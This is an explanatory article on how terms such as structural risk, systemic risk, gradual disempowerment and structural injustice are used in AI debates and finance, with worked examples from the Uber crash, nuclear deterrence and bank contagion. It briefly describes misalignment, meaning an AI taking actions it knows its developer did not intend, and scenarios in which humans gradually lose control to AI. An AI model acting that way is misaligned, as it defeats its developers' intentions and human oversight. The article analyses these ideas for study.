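# Structural risk, systemic risk, gradual disempowerment, structural injustice and sociotechnical harm: what the terms mean in debates about AI

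## What do the five terms refer to, and who uses them?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), structural risk, systemic risk, gradual disempowerment, structural injustice and sociotechnical harm are terms for damage that nobody can trace to a single faulty system or malicious user. The terms come from fields including AI safety, finance, European law and political philosophy. People in these fields make different assumptions about what causes such damage, who suffers it and who should prevent it. Only some of their disagreements remain once both sides explain what they mean.

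### Accidents, misuse and the remainder

Introductions to AI risk have often divided it into accidents and misuse. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse is when a person uses AI for a harmful purpose, such as faking a video of a politician. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this division draws attention to the last step in a causal chain, the system that failed or the person who abused it, and away from the incentives further back.

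Many harms fit neither heading. Suppose AI makes it cheaper for every firm in an industry to replace its clerks with software. The software works as advertised, no firm breaks the law, and any firm that held back would lose business to its rivals. Tens of thousands of clerks still lose their incomes. A better engineer or a kinder manager at one firm would have changed very little.

Later classifications still include such cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with abilities as broad as a person's), divides risk into four areas. One is misuse, in its usual sense. Two others, mistakes and misalignment, used to be grouped together as accidents. In a mistake, a system causes harm "without realizing it", while in misalignment it takes actions that it "knows" the developer did not intend. The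 last area is structural risks, which are harms from the interplay of many actors in which "no single agent is at fault".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks". It defines systemic risks as risks from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, and it includes effects on the labour market among them. So the clerks' case illustrates a systemic risk in this scheme and, going by Google DeepMind's definition, a structural risk in Google DeepMind's scheme.

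Both schemes define this category largely by the absence of a culprit or a malfunction, so it can include almost anything. The Google DeepMind document calls structural risks a much bigger category than the others, says that each such risk may need its own remedy, and then concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is damage or loss that has happened, or would happen, to people, groups, institutions or the environment. A hazard is a source or condition that could lead to harm. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

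Amazon's AI recruiting tool shows how hazard, harm and risk differ. Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu report in *The terminology of AI regulation* that it favoured male candidates over female ones. The hazard is the tool's bias towards men. The harm is that a qualified woman misses out on an interview. The risk depends on how often that would happen and how badly it would affect her, so it is close to nil while the tool is unused and high if recruiters follow its rankings for every vacancy, although the bias is the same in both cases. The distinction is easy to lose. Coleman and colleagues describe risk as something that has not yet occurred, but their example is a tool that had already favoured men.

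What turns a hazard into harm is exposure. ISO 12100, an international standard on the safety of machinery, places a "hazardous situation" between the two. In the example that *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes over from it, a hot surface is a hazard whether or not anyone is nearby, and the hazardous situation begins when a person comes within reach. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) puts the same thought into a formula:

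Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The formula can't be used for calculation, because the multiplication signs indicate only that the factors interact. But it does help identify which factors different people focus on. An engineer who retrains a biased model is working on the hazard, while a political philosopher who asks why the same group keeps ending up at risk is asking about exposure and vulnerability.

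Safety engineers, standards bodies and AI researchers largely agree on the definition of risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces it to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which many product safety standards build on. The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses it too. According to the same paper, risk can also mean variability under uncertainty in economics, and in finance it can mean uncertainty about the return on an investment, which includes the chance that the return is higher than expected.

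There is less agreement on the other two words. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, prefer "risk source" to "hazard" and treat the choice as a matter of taste. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as an "event or activity" that could cause harm. Read strictly, this definition excludes standing conditions, such as the competitive pressure on the firms that replaced their clerks, yet most of the five terms are about such conditions. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), included social disruption and environmental damage among its examples of harm, while the 2026 edition gives only loss of life and injury. Both lists open with "such as", so the shorter one does not exclude social harms, but readers of the newer glossary have less reason to think of them.

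The 2026 glossary also has no entry for harm itself, although its definitions of hazard and risk both rely on the word. Other sources differ in what they count as harm. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety engineers have traditionally dealt with physical and environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* has a broader list, which covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Gipiškis and colleagues include any "negative social development" that brings damage or loss, which is broad enough to cover slow changes that can't be tied to a specific time or event. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticizes the 2025 report for confusing harms with hazards.

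### Four groups of users

AI safety researchers usually study how to keep increasingly capable AI systems under human control and prevent catastrophes. AI ethics researchers usually study how AI affects fairness, rights and accountability, especially through systems already in use. Complex systems and finance researchers study how the links between the parts of a system cause failures that nobody would predict from the parts alone. Social scientists and political philosophers study how institutions distribute power, advantage and hardship, and who is responsible for the result.

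Many people belong to more than one group. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science when he and Dafoe published an article that AI safety researchers still cite. Atoosa Kasirzadeh holds a post in philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University and another at Google DeepMind. She was also in the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Two studies of how far AI safety and AI ethics overlap give somewhat different pictures. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. But when they sorted the 4,564 authors with at least two papers by the keywords in their work, 51% were "mixed". A single ethics keyword in a run of safety papers is enough to make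 an author mixed, so the 51% probably reflects shared vocabulary more than shared aims.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety and classified 95.4% of them as "disengagement", meaning that they neither engaged with the other field's positions nor combined its concerns with their own. The label doesn't imply hostility, since a paper could receive it just for never mentioning the other field, as was the case for 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers. A language model did the classification, and the researchers' own ratings of a sample matched it only moderately until they had read the model's explanations, so the exact percentage deserves some caution, although the gap between the fields is still very wide.

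Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found words about injustice and racial disparity almost exclusively in the ethics papers, and words about catastrophe almost exclusively in the safety papers. A writer on structural injustice and a writer on structural risk may therefore never have read each other's work. Neither study set out to cover finance researchers or political philosophers, and neither gives comparable figures for them.

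### The five terms

Systemic risk has two rows in the table because finance researchers and European lawmakers use the phrase to mean different things. The European definition refers to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which developers can build into many products.

| Term | What it refers to | Field of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Structural risk | Risk that arises because AI changes the incentives and environment in which people act, or because those incentives shape how people build and use AI | AI safety and governance, with a concept from social science |
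| Systemic risk (finance sense) | The risk that a whole system breaks down, as opposed to one of its parts | Finance and complex systems research |
| Systemic risk (AI Act sense) | A risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, with significant effect on the EU market and able to spread along the value chain | European law |
| Gradual disempowerment | The thesis of Kulveit and co-authors that humans could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them | AI safety |
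| Structural injustice | A condition in which ordinary social processes put some groups at risk of domination or deprivation while others benefit | Political philosophy |
| Sociotechnical harm | Harm that arises when a technical system interacts with social conditions, including existing inequalities of power | AI ethics, with roots in science and technology studies, the social study of how people make and use technology |

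The terms refer to different kinds of things. Structural risk and both senses of systemic risk refer to what might happen. Sociotechnical harm covers both damage people have already suffered and damage they may suffer in the future. Gradual disempowerment is a claim about where the world could be heading.

Structural injustice is harder to establish because the term includes a moral judgment. In *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown 2024), a collection by scholars of politics, philosophy and law, Jonathan Wolff treats structural harm as merely an unfortunate outcome of social processes. He argues that calling it an injustice requires an identifiable reason for thinking it unjust. The clerks' loss of income is plainly a harm, but whether it is an injustice depends on further facts, such as who gained from the change and whether the clerks had any real alternative.

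### "Structural" and "systemic"

In everyday English, "structural" and "systemic" are nearly interchangeable. A structural or systemic problem in a health service is usually one that comes from how the service works and that replacing one manager won't fix. Philosophers also use the words interchangeably. The Royal Institute of Philosophy, announcing a lecture by the philosopher Sally Haslanger, noted that speakers often use "systemic injustice" and "structural injustice" in this way. In the resulting paper, *Systemic and Structural Injustice* (2022), Haslanger calls the meanings of both terms elusive. In her account, structures are parts of larger social systems, and a structure can be bad in itself or only in combination with others.

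The terms have separate technical histories. "Structural" came into AI debates from social science, which contrasts structure (the rules, incentives and positions that people find themselves in) with agency (what a particular person chooses to do). The word's moral use predates these debates. The earliest use of "structural injustice" that Estlund (2020) found is in a *New York Times* report of October 1971 about Catholic bishops who wanted the Church to count the injustice of major social institutions as a form of sin.

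"Systemic" has at least three technical uses. In finance it concerns the breakdown of a whole system, and in the AI Act it concerns the reach and capabilities of certain AI models. Bengio and colleagues use it for changes in behaviour, organisations and society, and note in their glossary that the AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently. Gipiškis and colleagues follow the AI Act and note in a footnote that finance has another definition.

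In writing on AI safety, the meanings of "systemic" and "structural" sometimes overlap. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* uses "systemic hazard" for a hazard that comes from the wider sociotechnical system, including an organisation's management and safety culture. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have called much of that structural. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) connects structural risk to complex systems research, which studies how connected and adaptive populations produce behaviour that is not apparent from the starting conditions. Readers therefore need to check how each text defines these terms.

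### Five questions to ask of every term

The same questions can serve for all five terms, and the clerks show why the answers matter.

1. What causes the harm? One observer blames the software, another the competition between firms, and a third the rules of ownership that send the savings to shareholders. They may agree on every fact about the layoffs.

2. Who suffers it? It might be the clerks, the poorest of them, their whole region, or eventually everyone who lives by selling their work. Writers on structural injustice look for groups that lose while others gain. Gradual disempowerment is a thesis about humans in general.

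3. When does it happen? In early 2026 *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI systems that act on a user's behalf, described the structural risks of such systems as mostly theoretical so far. Roytburg and Miller characterise AI ethics as a field about immediate harms. These statements are compatible, because one is about a recent kind of AI system and the other about decades of automated decisions, but a reader who takes "structural" to cover both will think that somebody is wrong.

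4. How large must it be? The thresholds lie far apart. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* reserves "existential risk" for whatever could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. The AI Act asks for a significant effect on the EU market. For Wolff, significant harm to a group is enough, or even the risk of it, provided that the other conditions of structural injustice hold.

5. Who should act? If one firm's restraint would only have handed its business to a rival, advice to that firm is of little use, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe accordingly look to shared norms and institutions. Political philosophers add the matter of responsibility. Several contributors to Browne and McKeown's collection ask who must answer for an outcome that nobody can trace to a particular person, and they reach different conclusions.

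## What does "structural risk" mean in AI safety?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk from AI in February 2019, in a short article on accidents and misuse. Other writers soon adopted the phrase, but some use it to mean a way of examining any risk, and others to mean a separate group of risks.

### Changing one agent's behaviour

When AI causes harm, governments and engineers tend to respond to the last event before it. If a person misused AI, the natural responses are ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous technology and punishment. If a system malfunctioned, engineers try to build interpretable systems that cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider these measures useful, but they argue that the causes often go back much further and that someone could have intervened at each earlier step.

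Both responses also focus on a single agent and assume that the harm would have been much less likely if that agent had behaved differently. In cases of misuse, the agent is a malicious person who could have had different motives or lacked access to the technology, and in accidents it is an engineer who could have been more patient, competent or cautious. A structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently.

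Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the snow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty hikers cross a slope and each has an independent 5% chance of starting an avalanche. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Keeping one hiker at home lowers it only to 62%, while a gentler route that cuts each hiker's chance to 1% lowers it to 18%.

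The result depends on who counts as an agent. If all twenty hikers belong to one club and the club is the agent, it can remove the whole risk by cancelling the trip. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't say whether an agent is a person, a company or a state. The choice matters for AI because a few companies build the most capable systems.

### How AI changes incentives

A structural perspective raises two questions about AI. One is whether AI could pressure even competent, well-meaning decision-makers into making harmful or dangerous choices. The other is whether existing pressures lead people to build and use AI dangerously.

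Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railways before the First World War to show that working technology can have the first effect. Train schedules interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. A government that was unsure of its neighbour's intentions couldn't take a small precaution and wait, and a full mobilisation could look like preparation for an attack even if the motive was defence. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways contributed to the war, so the example illustrates this kind of harm but doesn't prove that it happened.

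Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example concerns nuclear deterrence. A state with a secure second-strike capability can retaliate even after a surprise nuclear attack, which gives its rivals a strong reason not to attack. AI could weaken this security by analysing surveillance data well enough to locate the missiles, submarines and command systems that a state needs for retaliation. A government that feared losing them might escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. Any resulting war might involve no AI weapons, but AI would still have made it more likely. A promise not to track a rival's submarines would do little to help, since the rival couldn't be sure that the government was keeping it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible the scenario is.

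They suggest similar mechanisms in other areas. If AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders, states have more reason to break into each other's networks early. If it gives big companies a growing cost advantage, markets may turn into monopolies. AI may also make it more attractive to replace workers with machines and easier to collect and sell personal data.

### How incentives shape AI

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, relying on later investigations, wrote that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress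 a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings nine months after the article. It gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing causes included poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a failure to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB traced all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

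These findings support part of the structural account. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety by switching off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations by Volvo, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. The agency's chairman called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", which is very close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own phrase. But the commentators who had blamed the vision system were also partly right. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but didn't recognise her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's list of causes also doesn't include competition or pressure from the chief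 executive, so the claim about incentives rests on the earlier reporting.

The case also shows that the question about one agent is ambiguous, because it can be about a single event or a recurring kind of harm. An attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent this crash. But replacing her would have done much less to prevent the next crash, involving another bored operator in another car with the same braking disabled. The question is therefore more useful for recurring harms than for single events.

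Governments can change such pressures within their own borders through regulation and liability law, if regulators have enough money and expertise. No authority can do the same between states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who said that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and thereby gained an advantage in speed. Every state can reason this way and still end up with weapons it considers unsafe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think a single company's efforts are suited to problems such as accidental algorithmic bias, but that many other risks require coordinated change. For that, states need to agree on what the problem is and what conduct is acceptable, and they need ways to monitor compliance and punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer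 as evidence that states sometimes manage this.

### A perspective or a category?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write about a structural perspective in most of their 2019 article. Near the end, however, they say that "structural risks are also collective risks", which makes "structural risk" sound like the name of a kind of risk.

Sam Clarke, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, addressed the resulting confusion in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone. They describe taking a structural perspective as examining how incentives make even competent and well-meaning people likely to act in harmful ways. Anyone can take this perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so they argue that it makes no more sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural than to ask what proportion of wars is geographical.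 They suggest asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

Clarke and Whittlestone nevertheless describe two categories, which match the two directions of cause in the 2019 article. "AI risks with structural causes" include the Uber crash, and "non-AI risks partly caused by AI" include nuclear war after AI has exposed a state's weapons. Neither category excludes accidents or misuse. For example, researchers may release a language model to build their reputations, and someone may then use it for mass misinformation, which is misuse with a structural cause. Other cases require no malice or incompetence. In some stories of AI catastrophe, companies and armies hand over control step by step because they would otherwise fall behind, an idea close to gradual disempowerment. In a footnote,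 Clarke and Whittlestone allow that one could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, but warn that the boundaries would be vague.

Clarke later lost some confidence in the scheme. In a reply under the post, he wrote that the scheme mostly added confusing abstraction. Things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often all three, and it is unclear what it would mean for a risk to be "mostly" one of them.

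Many writers use the category anyway. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks as three kinds that organisations need to manage, and refers readers to Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the third. This is a little odd, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that many such risks are beyond any one organisation's control.

*How are AI agents used?* lists specific structural risks. AI agents that edit encyclopedias at scale might make what people read less diverse. Agents could also flood government websites or emergency phone lines designed for human callers, and many simultaneous withdrawals by financial agents could cause a bank run. The paper concludes that structural risks have not yet materialised. That makes sense if the term refers to events like these, but it would make little sense if the term referred to a perspective, because incentives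 were already affecting the safety of AI systems in 2018. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* uses the term in both ways. It calls one particular problem a "current structural risk", and it also recommends a structural perspective on the grounds that risks depend on many factors and on one another.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Rohin Shah, Dafoe and their colleagues at Google DeepMind define a harm as structural if it comes from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and if no single change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented it. They say their four areas of risk are not a categorisation, because the areas overlap and leave gaps. They grouped risks by the kind of remedy required, and structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can do little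 to create.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 test was whether the level of risk would stay about the same, while Google DeepMind's definition depends on whether the harm would still have happened. By that definition, the Uber crash probably wasn't structural, since a more attentive operator could have prevented it. The document also describes structural risks as harms for which no single agent is "at fault", which is a different criterion. Suppose that ten companies release unsafe systems because each fears the other nine. Caution at one company might change nothing, but all ten could still be at fault.

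In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer called Justin defines structural risks as those in which harm accumulates from many events and nobody can blame a specific actor or action. The main example is petroleum, which has led to air pollution, microplastics and rising seas. Justin also cites the economist William Stanley Jevons, who worried in the nineteenth century that Britain would run out of coal and so didn't explore what would happen if it kept burning fossil fuels. Justin suggests that today's focus on misuse and misalignment could be a similar mistake, a preoccupation with the first obstacle that comes to mind. This is a good warning about forecasting, but petroleum is a strange example of harm without blame, since people regularly blame oil companies and governments for these effects.

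### Does "accident" hide negligence?

*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is mainly about blame ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, argues that calling an AI catastrophe an accident absolves the people who developed and deployed the technology, although they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He also objects to "misuse", because it suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world. Almost nobody wants that, he argues, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

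Krueger also claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, then recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer. But a claim about proportions makes no sense on their account. They could accept the claim if he restated it to say that incentives contribute heavily to most routes to catastrophe.

Many replies to Krueger were about what "accident" means. John Wentworth associates the word with a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, as in industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes pointed out that Jimmy Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu, by contrast, observed that people who work on road safety are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody is responsible. Seb Farquhar thought Krueger meant harm that is negligent but unintended, which falls between accident and misuse.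 Rob Bensinger warned against naming the risk after recklessness, because researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning wasn't about them.

Shah replied that "accident" does invite blame when a company has released a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" suggests that the problem lay in the structure and that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" was often more accurate, because people who hear about accidents assume that developers just need to be more careful, when incentives keep pushing developers to be less careful.

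Later usage gives Shah's remark some support. His Google DeepMind document, two years later, describes structural risks as harms without a single culprit. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI companies may complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, "not through negligence or malice" but through the way organisations work. Krueger would probably call some of that drift negligence. So "structural", which he prefers because it describes causes more accurately, can have the same effect that he dislikes in "accident".

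But a structural explanation doesn't have to excuse anyone. Krueger's post includes a slide on legal degrees of culpability, and a commenter under Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists them: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness, negligence and accident. By this scale, a company is reckless if it releases a system knowing that the system might cause a disaster, even if competitive pressure explains why several companies are likely to do the same.

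Byrnes asked Krueger how much of their argument was about connotations rather than what would actually happen, and a good deal of it was. They agreed that accident and misuse are a poor way to divide the risks. Byrnes gave an example that fits neither category, in which two countries use AGI to try to win a war and humanity dies in the crossfire. The systems do what their designers intended, and neither country is necessarily a bad actor. Byrnes and Krueger still disagreed about policy. Byrnes thinks people need a technical manual for building AGI safely, because they can't put off building it forever. Krueger considers the manual an extremely ambitious goal and thinks it would be easier for people to agree never to build AGI than to agree to wait until it is safe.

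### Three kinds of cause

In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) tries to make structural risk something researchers can map and simulate. The latest version, from May 2025, defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider sociotechnical system, including incentives, chains of events and imbalances of power. A structural risk in this sense is a process that may lead to harm, not the probability and severity of that harm.

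Kilian divides structural risks by what sets the process going.

| Category | What comes first | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent structural causes | Existing norms and incentives | Open-source norms that help untested models to spread; pressure on businesses and governments to leave decisions to AI |
| Antecedent AI system causes | What AI systems do or make possible | Algorithms that steer social media users towards extreme content; models that help people to design weapons; AI that can find hidden nuclear forces |
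| Deleterious feedback loops | Reactions that reinforce one another | Companies and states that race to develop AI and cut corners on safety |

The first two categories correspond roughly to the two directions of causation in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. Kilian adds the third because of its role in escalation, and illustrates it with the rivalry between the United States and China. China removed barriers between civilian research and its army, which increased American distrust. The United States then restricted exports of advanced chips to China, which created a black market in chips and accelerated China's efforts to make its own. This gave both countries more reasons to race.

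A list of separate causes would miss what the loop shows, but the categories are hard to keep apart. Kilian writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops and compares classifying them to the chicken-and-egg problem. He counts the use of AI to design a bioweapon as an AI system cause because AI lowers the barrier for a wide range of people at once, although most other schemes would call it misuse. His evidence is also uneven. He relies partly on what is "widely believed" for the claim that algorithms contributed to political polarisation and the Brexit result.

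Kilian, citing Clarke, concedes that structural risks are hard to disentangle and can be clearer when treated as a perspective. Elsewhere he cites Clarke and Krueger for the view that most AI risks are inherently structural. Krueger did say this about existential risk, but Clarke and Whittlestone reject such claims in their post.

In the more practical part of his framework, Kilian names trust, power and incentives as what drives the processes, and traces each from individuals and companies up to states and the world. For instance, a company may bypass safety standards because of market pressure, and a state may put untested AI into its weapons because it distrusts a rival. The remedies would differ, since a national regulator could deal with the company but not with the rival state. People can use the framework this way without deciding which risks are structural.

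### Structural causes of "systemic" risks

*AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019), by Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, appeared in the same year as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article and drew the same contrast between agency and structure, but called the resulting risks "systemic". In the paper, systemic risks are harmful effects that arise from AI's interaction with society, the economy and politics, and for which no individual can be held accountable. This differs from the term's meaning in finance and in the AI Act. The paper uses "structural" for the approach that helps people understand such effects. Its conclusion repeats Zwetsloot and Dafoe's remark about collective risks, with "systemic" in place of "structural".

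The looser use of "systemic" has persisted. In the talk *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker groups all risks other than misuse and misalignment as "everything else" and then calls them systemic risks. The speaker's example is social media, whose effects were delayed because people first had to change their behaviour.

Schim van der Loeff and colleagues illustrate their approach with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a company that used personal data for political messaging. The public and regulators focused on the illegal sharing of data and paid less attention to how AI-driven targeting can affect elections, so companies could continue the practice with data they had obtained legally.

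In their longest example, which is hypothetical, an AI model predicts that in five years maize yields will fall by 20% in a region that grows 10% of the world's maize, a loss of about 2% of world production. The forecast is accurate and could help governments prepare. But growers may hoard maize in expectation of higher prices, and exporting countries may ban exports, as some did during the food crisis of 2008. Prices could then rise far more than the shortage alone would justify, and the roughly 820 million people who already lacked secure access to food would suffer most. In another version, a powerful country learns that its own farmland will deteriorate more than its neighbour's, which gives it a new reason to seize some of its neighbour's land.

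To prevent this, Schim van der Loeff and colleagues suggest that the company behind the model should share forecasts only with appropriate recipients and under specific conditions, and work with regulators who monitor food prices. If that worked, one company's decision would have prevented the harm, so the risk would not have been structural by Google DeepMind's later definition. It would become structural once several companies could make the same forecast, because restricting one company's forecasts would then achieve little unless the others restricted theirs.

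## What does "systemic risk" mean in finance and complex systems research?

Schim van der Loeff and colleagues called a risk systemic when no individual was accountable for the harm. In finance, the term has an older meaning that doesn't depend on accountability. If reckless lending by one bank's managers could bring down the banking system, the risk is systemic even though the managers are clearly to blame.

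### Definitions in finance

Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?*, define systemic risk as the chance of "breakdowns in an entire system". The evidence for it is that most or all of the system's parts move together, as when many banks fail at about the same time or many securities prices fall at once. A single bank failure in an otherwise healthy system doesn't count, even if the bank's owners lose heavily.

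Kaufman and Scott also found that other writers used the term for three things. Some meant a macroshock, a big event that hurts most of the economy at once, and usually did not specify how the damage reaches each bank. Others meant a chain reaction, in which one institution's failure causes the next. A third group meant a common shock, in which one bank suffers a loss and investors withdraw money from other banks that appear to have similar investments.

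The best-known definition of the chain reaction, which Kaufman published in the 1990s, refers to "a series of successive losses along a chain" of institutions or markets. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, quoted it as one of three definitions that he considered inconsistent with one another. The trigger is any "event" in Kaufman's definition, a "modest economic shock" in another, and a default by one market participant in the third. Schwarcz concluded that the definitions share only the idea of a trigger that causes a chain of bad economic consequences. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, credit Kaufman's definition to Schwarcz and present it as a refinement that followed the 2008 financial crisis, although it predates the crisis.

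Schwarcz's own argument covers markets as well as banks. Many companies now raise money directly from investors, so trouble in financial markets can cut off their funding without any bank failing first. He compares the problem to a tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze a shared pasture because each gains from adding animals and bears only part of the damage. Similarly, no financial firm has enough reason to limit its risk-taking for the sake of everyone else unless regulation forces it to. This is a structural cause in the sense of the previous section, since the incentive affects careful firms as well as reckless ones.

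European lawmakers put more weight on the consequences. In 2010 the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to watch for threats to financial stability. Article 2(c) of the founding regulation, which Hacker and colleagues quote, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". The wording is close to a 2009 definition by the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements. According to *The Reduction of Systemic Risk in the United States Financial System*, that definition covers impairment of "all or parts" of the financial system.

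An event can therefore meet the definition in Article 2(c) without meeting Kaufman and Scott's. If card payments stopped across Europe for a week, the serious harm to shops and households might be enough for Article 2(c), but there might be no cluster of bank failures to satisfy Kaufman and Scott's definition.

*Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, a review written several years after Kaufman and Scott's article, found the term still "vague and amorphous". Its author asked whether regulators could use it to identify in advance the firms whose failure would cause significant economic damage. That is difficult even with a clear definition, because the damage depends on the firm's connections as well as on the firm itself.

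### Contagion and common exposure

Contagion is the spread of failure from one part of a system to others through the links between them. Suppose that bank A owes bank B 10, B owes C 8, and C owes D 5. Each bank has some capital, which is what it owns minus what it owes, and it fails if its losses exceed its capital. Assume zero recovery, meaning that a failed bank's lenders get nothing back. If A fails, B loses 10. If that exceeds B's capital, B fails too and C loses 8, and if C then fails, D loses 5.

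| Bank | Capital | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 10, owed by A | Fails |
| C | 7 | 8, owed by B | Fails |
| D | 9 | 5, owed by C | Survives with 4 |

If C had started with capital of 9, it would have absorbed the loss of 8 and survived with 1. It could then have paid D in full, and the cascade would have stopped at B. Kaufman and Scott's general rule is that a failure keeps spreading along the chain only while each bank's loss exceeds its capital.

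C never lent anything to A, and its managers could not have seen the danger in their loan to B without knowing about B's loan to A. The risk of a cascade is a property of the network rather than of any one bank, because it depends on who lent to whom as well as on the amounts. If A had borrowed 5 from B and 5 from C, instead of 10 from B, it would still have defaulted on 10, and B and C would have had the same capital as before. But each would have lost only 5, and no other bank would have failed.

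Common exposure is the dependence of many parts on the same thing, so that they can fail together without passing losses to one another. Suppose now that B, C and D have never lent each other anything, but each owns 10 worth of the same mortgage bonds, which lose 80% of their value. Each bank loses 8, so B and C fail and D survives, as before. Limits on lending between banks could have prevented the failures in the first case but not in the second, where the banks needed to own different assets. Extra capital would have saved C in both cases, but it would have spared D a loss only in the first.

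Real crises often combine contagion and common shocks. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) describes a hub-and-spoke network, in which many small institutions have claims on one large institution and none on each other. If the large one gets into trouble, all the small ones do too, because they share an exposure to it and the trouble reaches them through their claims. A struggling bank can also sell its assets in a hurry, which lowers the price of assets that other banks hold. Kaufman and Scott extend "contagion" to cover common shocks as well, on the grounds that investors' fear spreads from one bank to similar ones.

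They found that common shocks appeared to be more frequent than chain reactions, at least in the short term, and found little if any evidence that the insolvency of one American bank had directly caused the insolvency of sound ones. Their main case is Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States when it failed in 1984. Nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The government protected all its creditors, so none of those banks lost anything. Congressional staff later calculated that a loss of 10 cents on the dollar would have made none of them insolvent, and that a loss of 60 cents, more than ten times the estimated loss, would have made only 27 insolvent.

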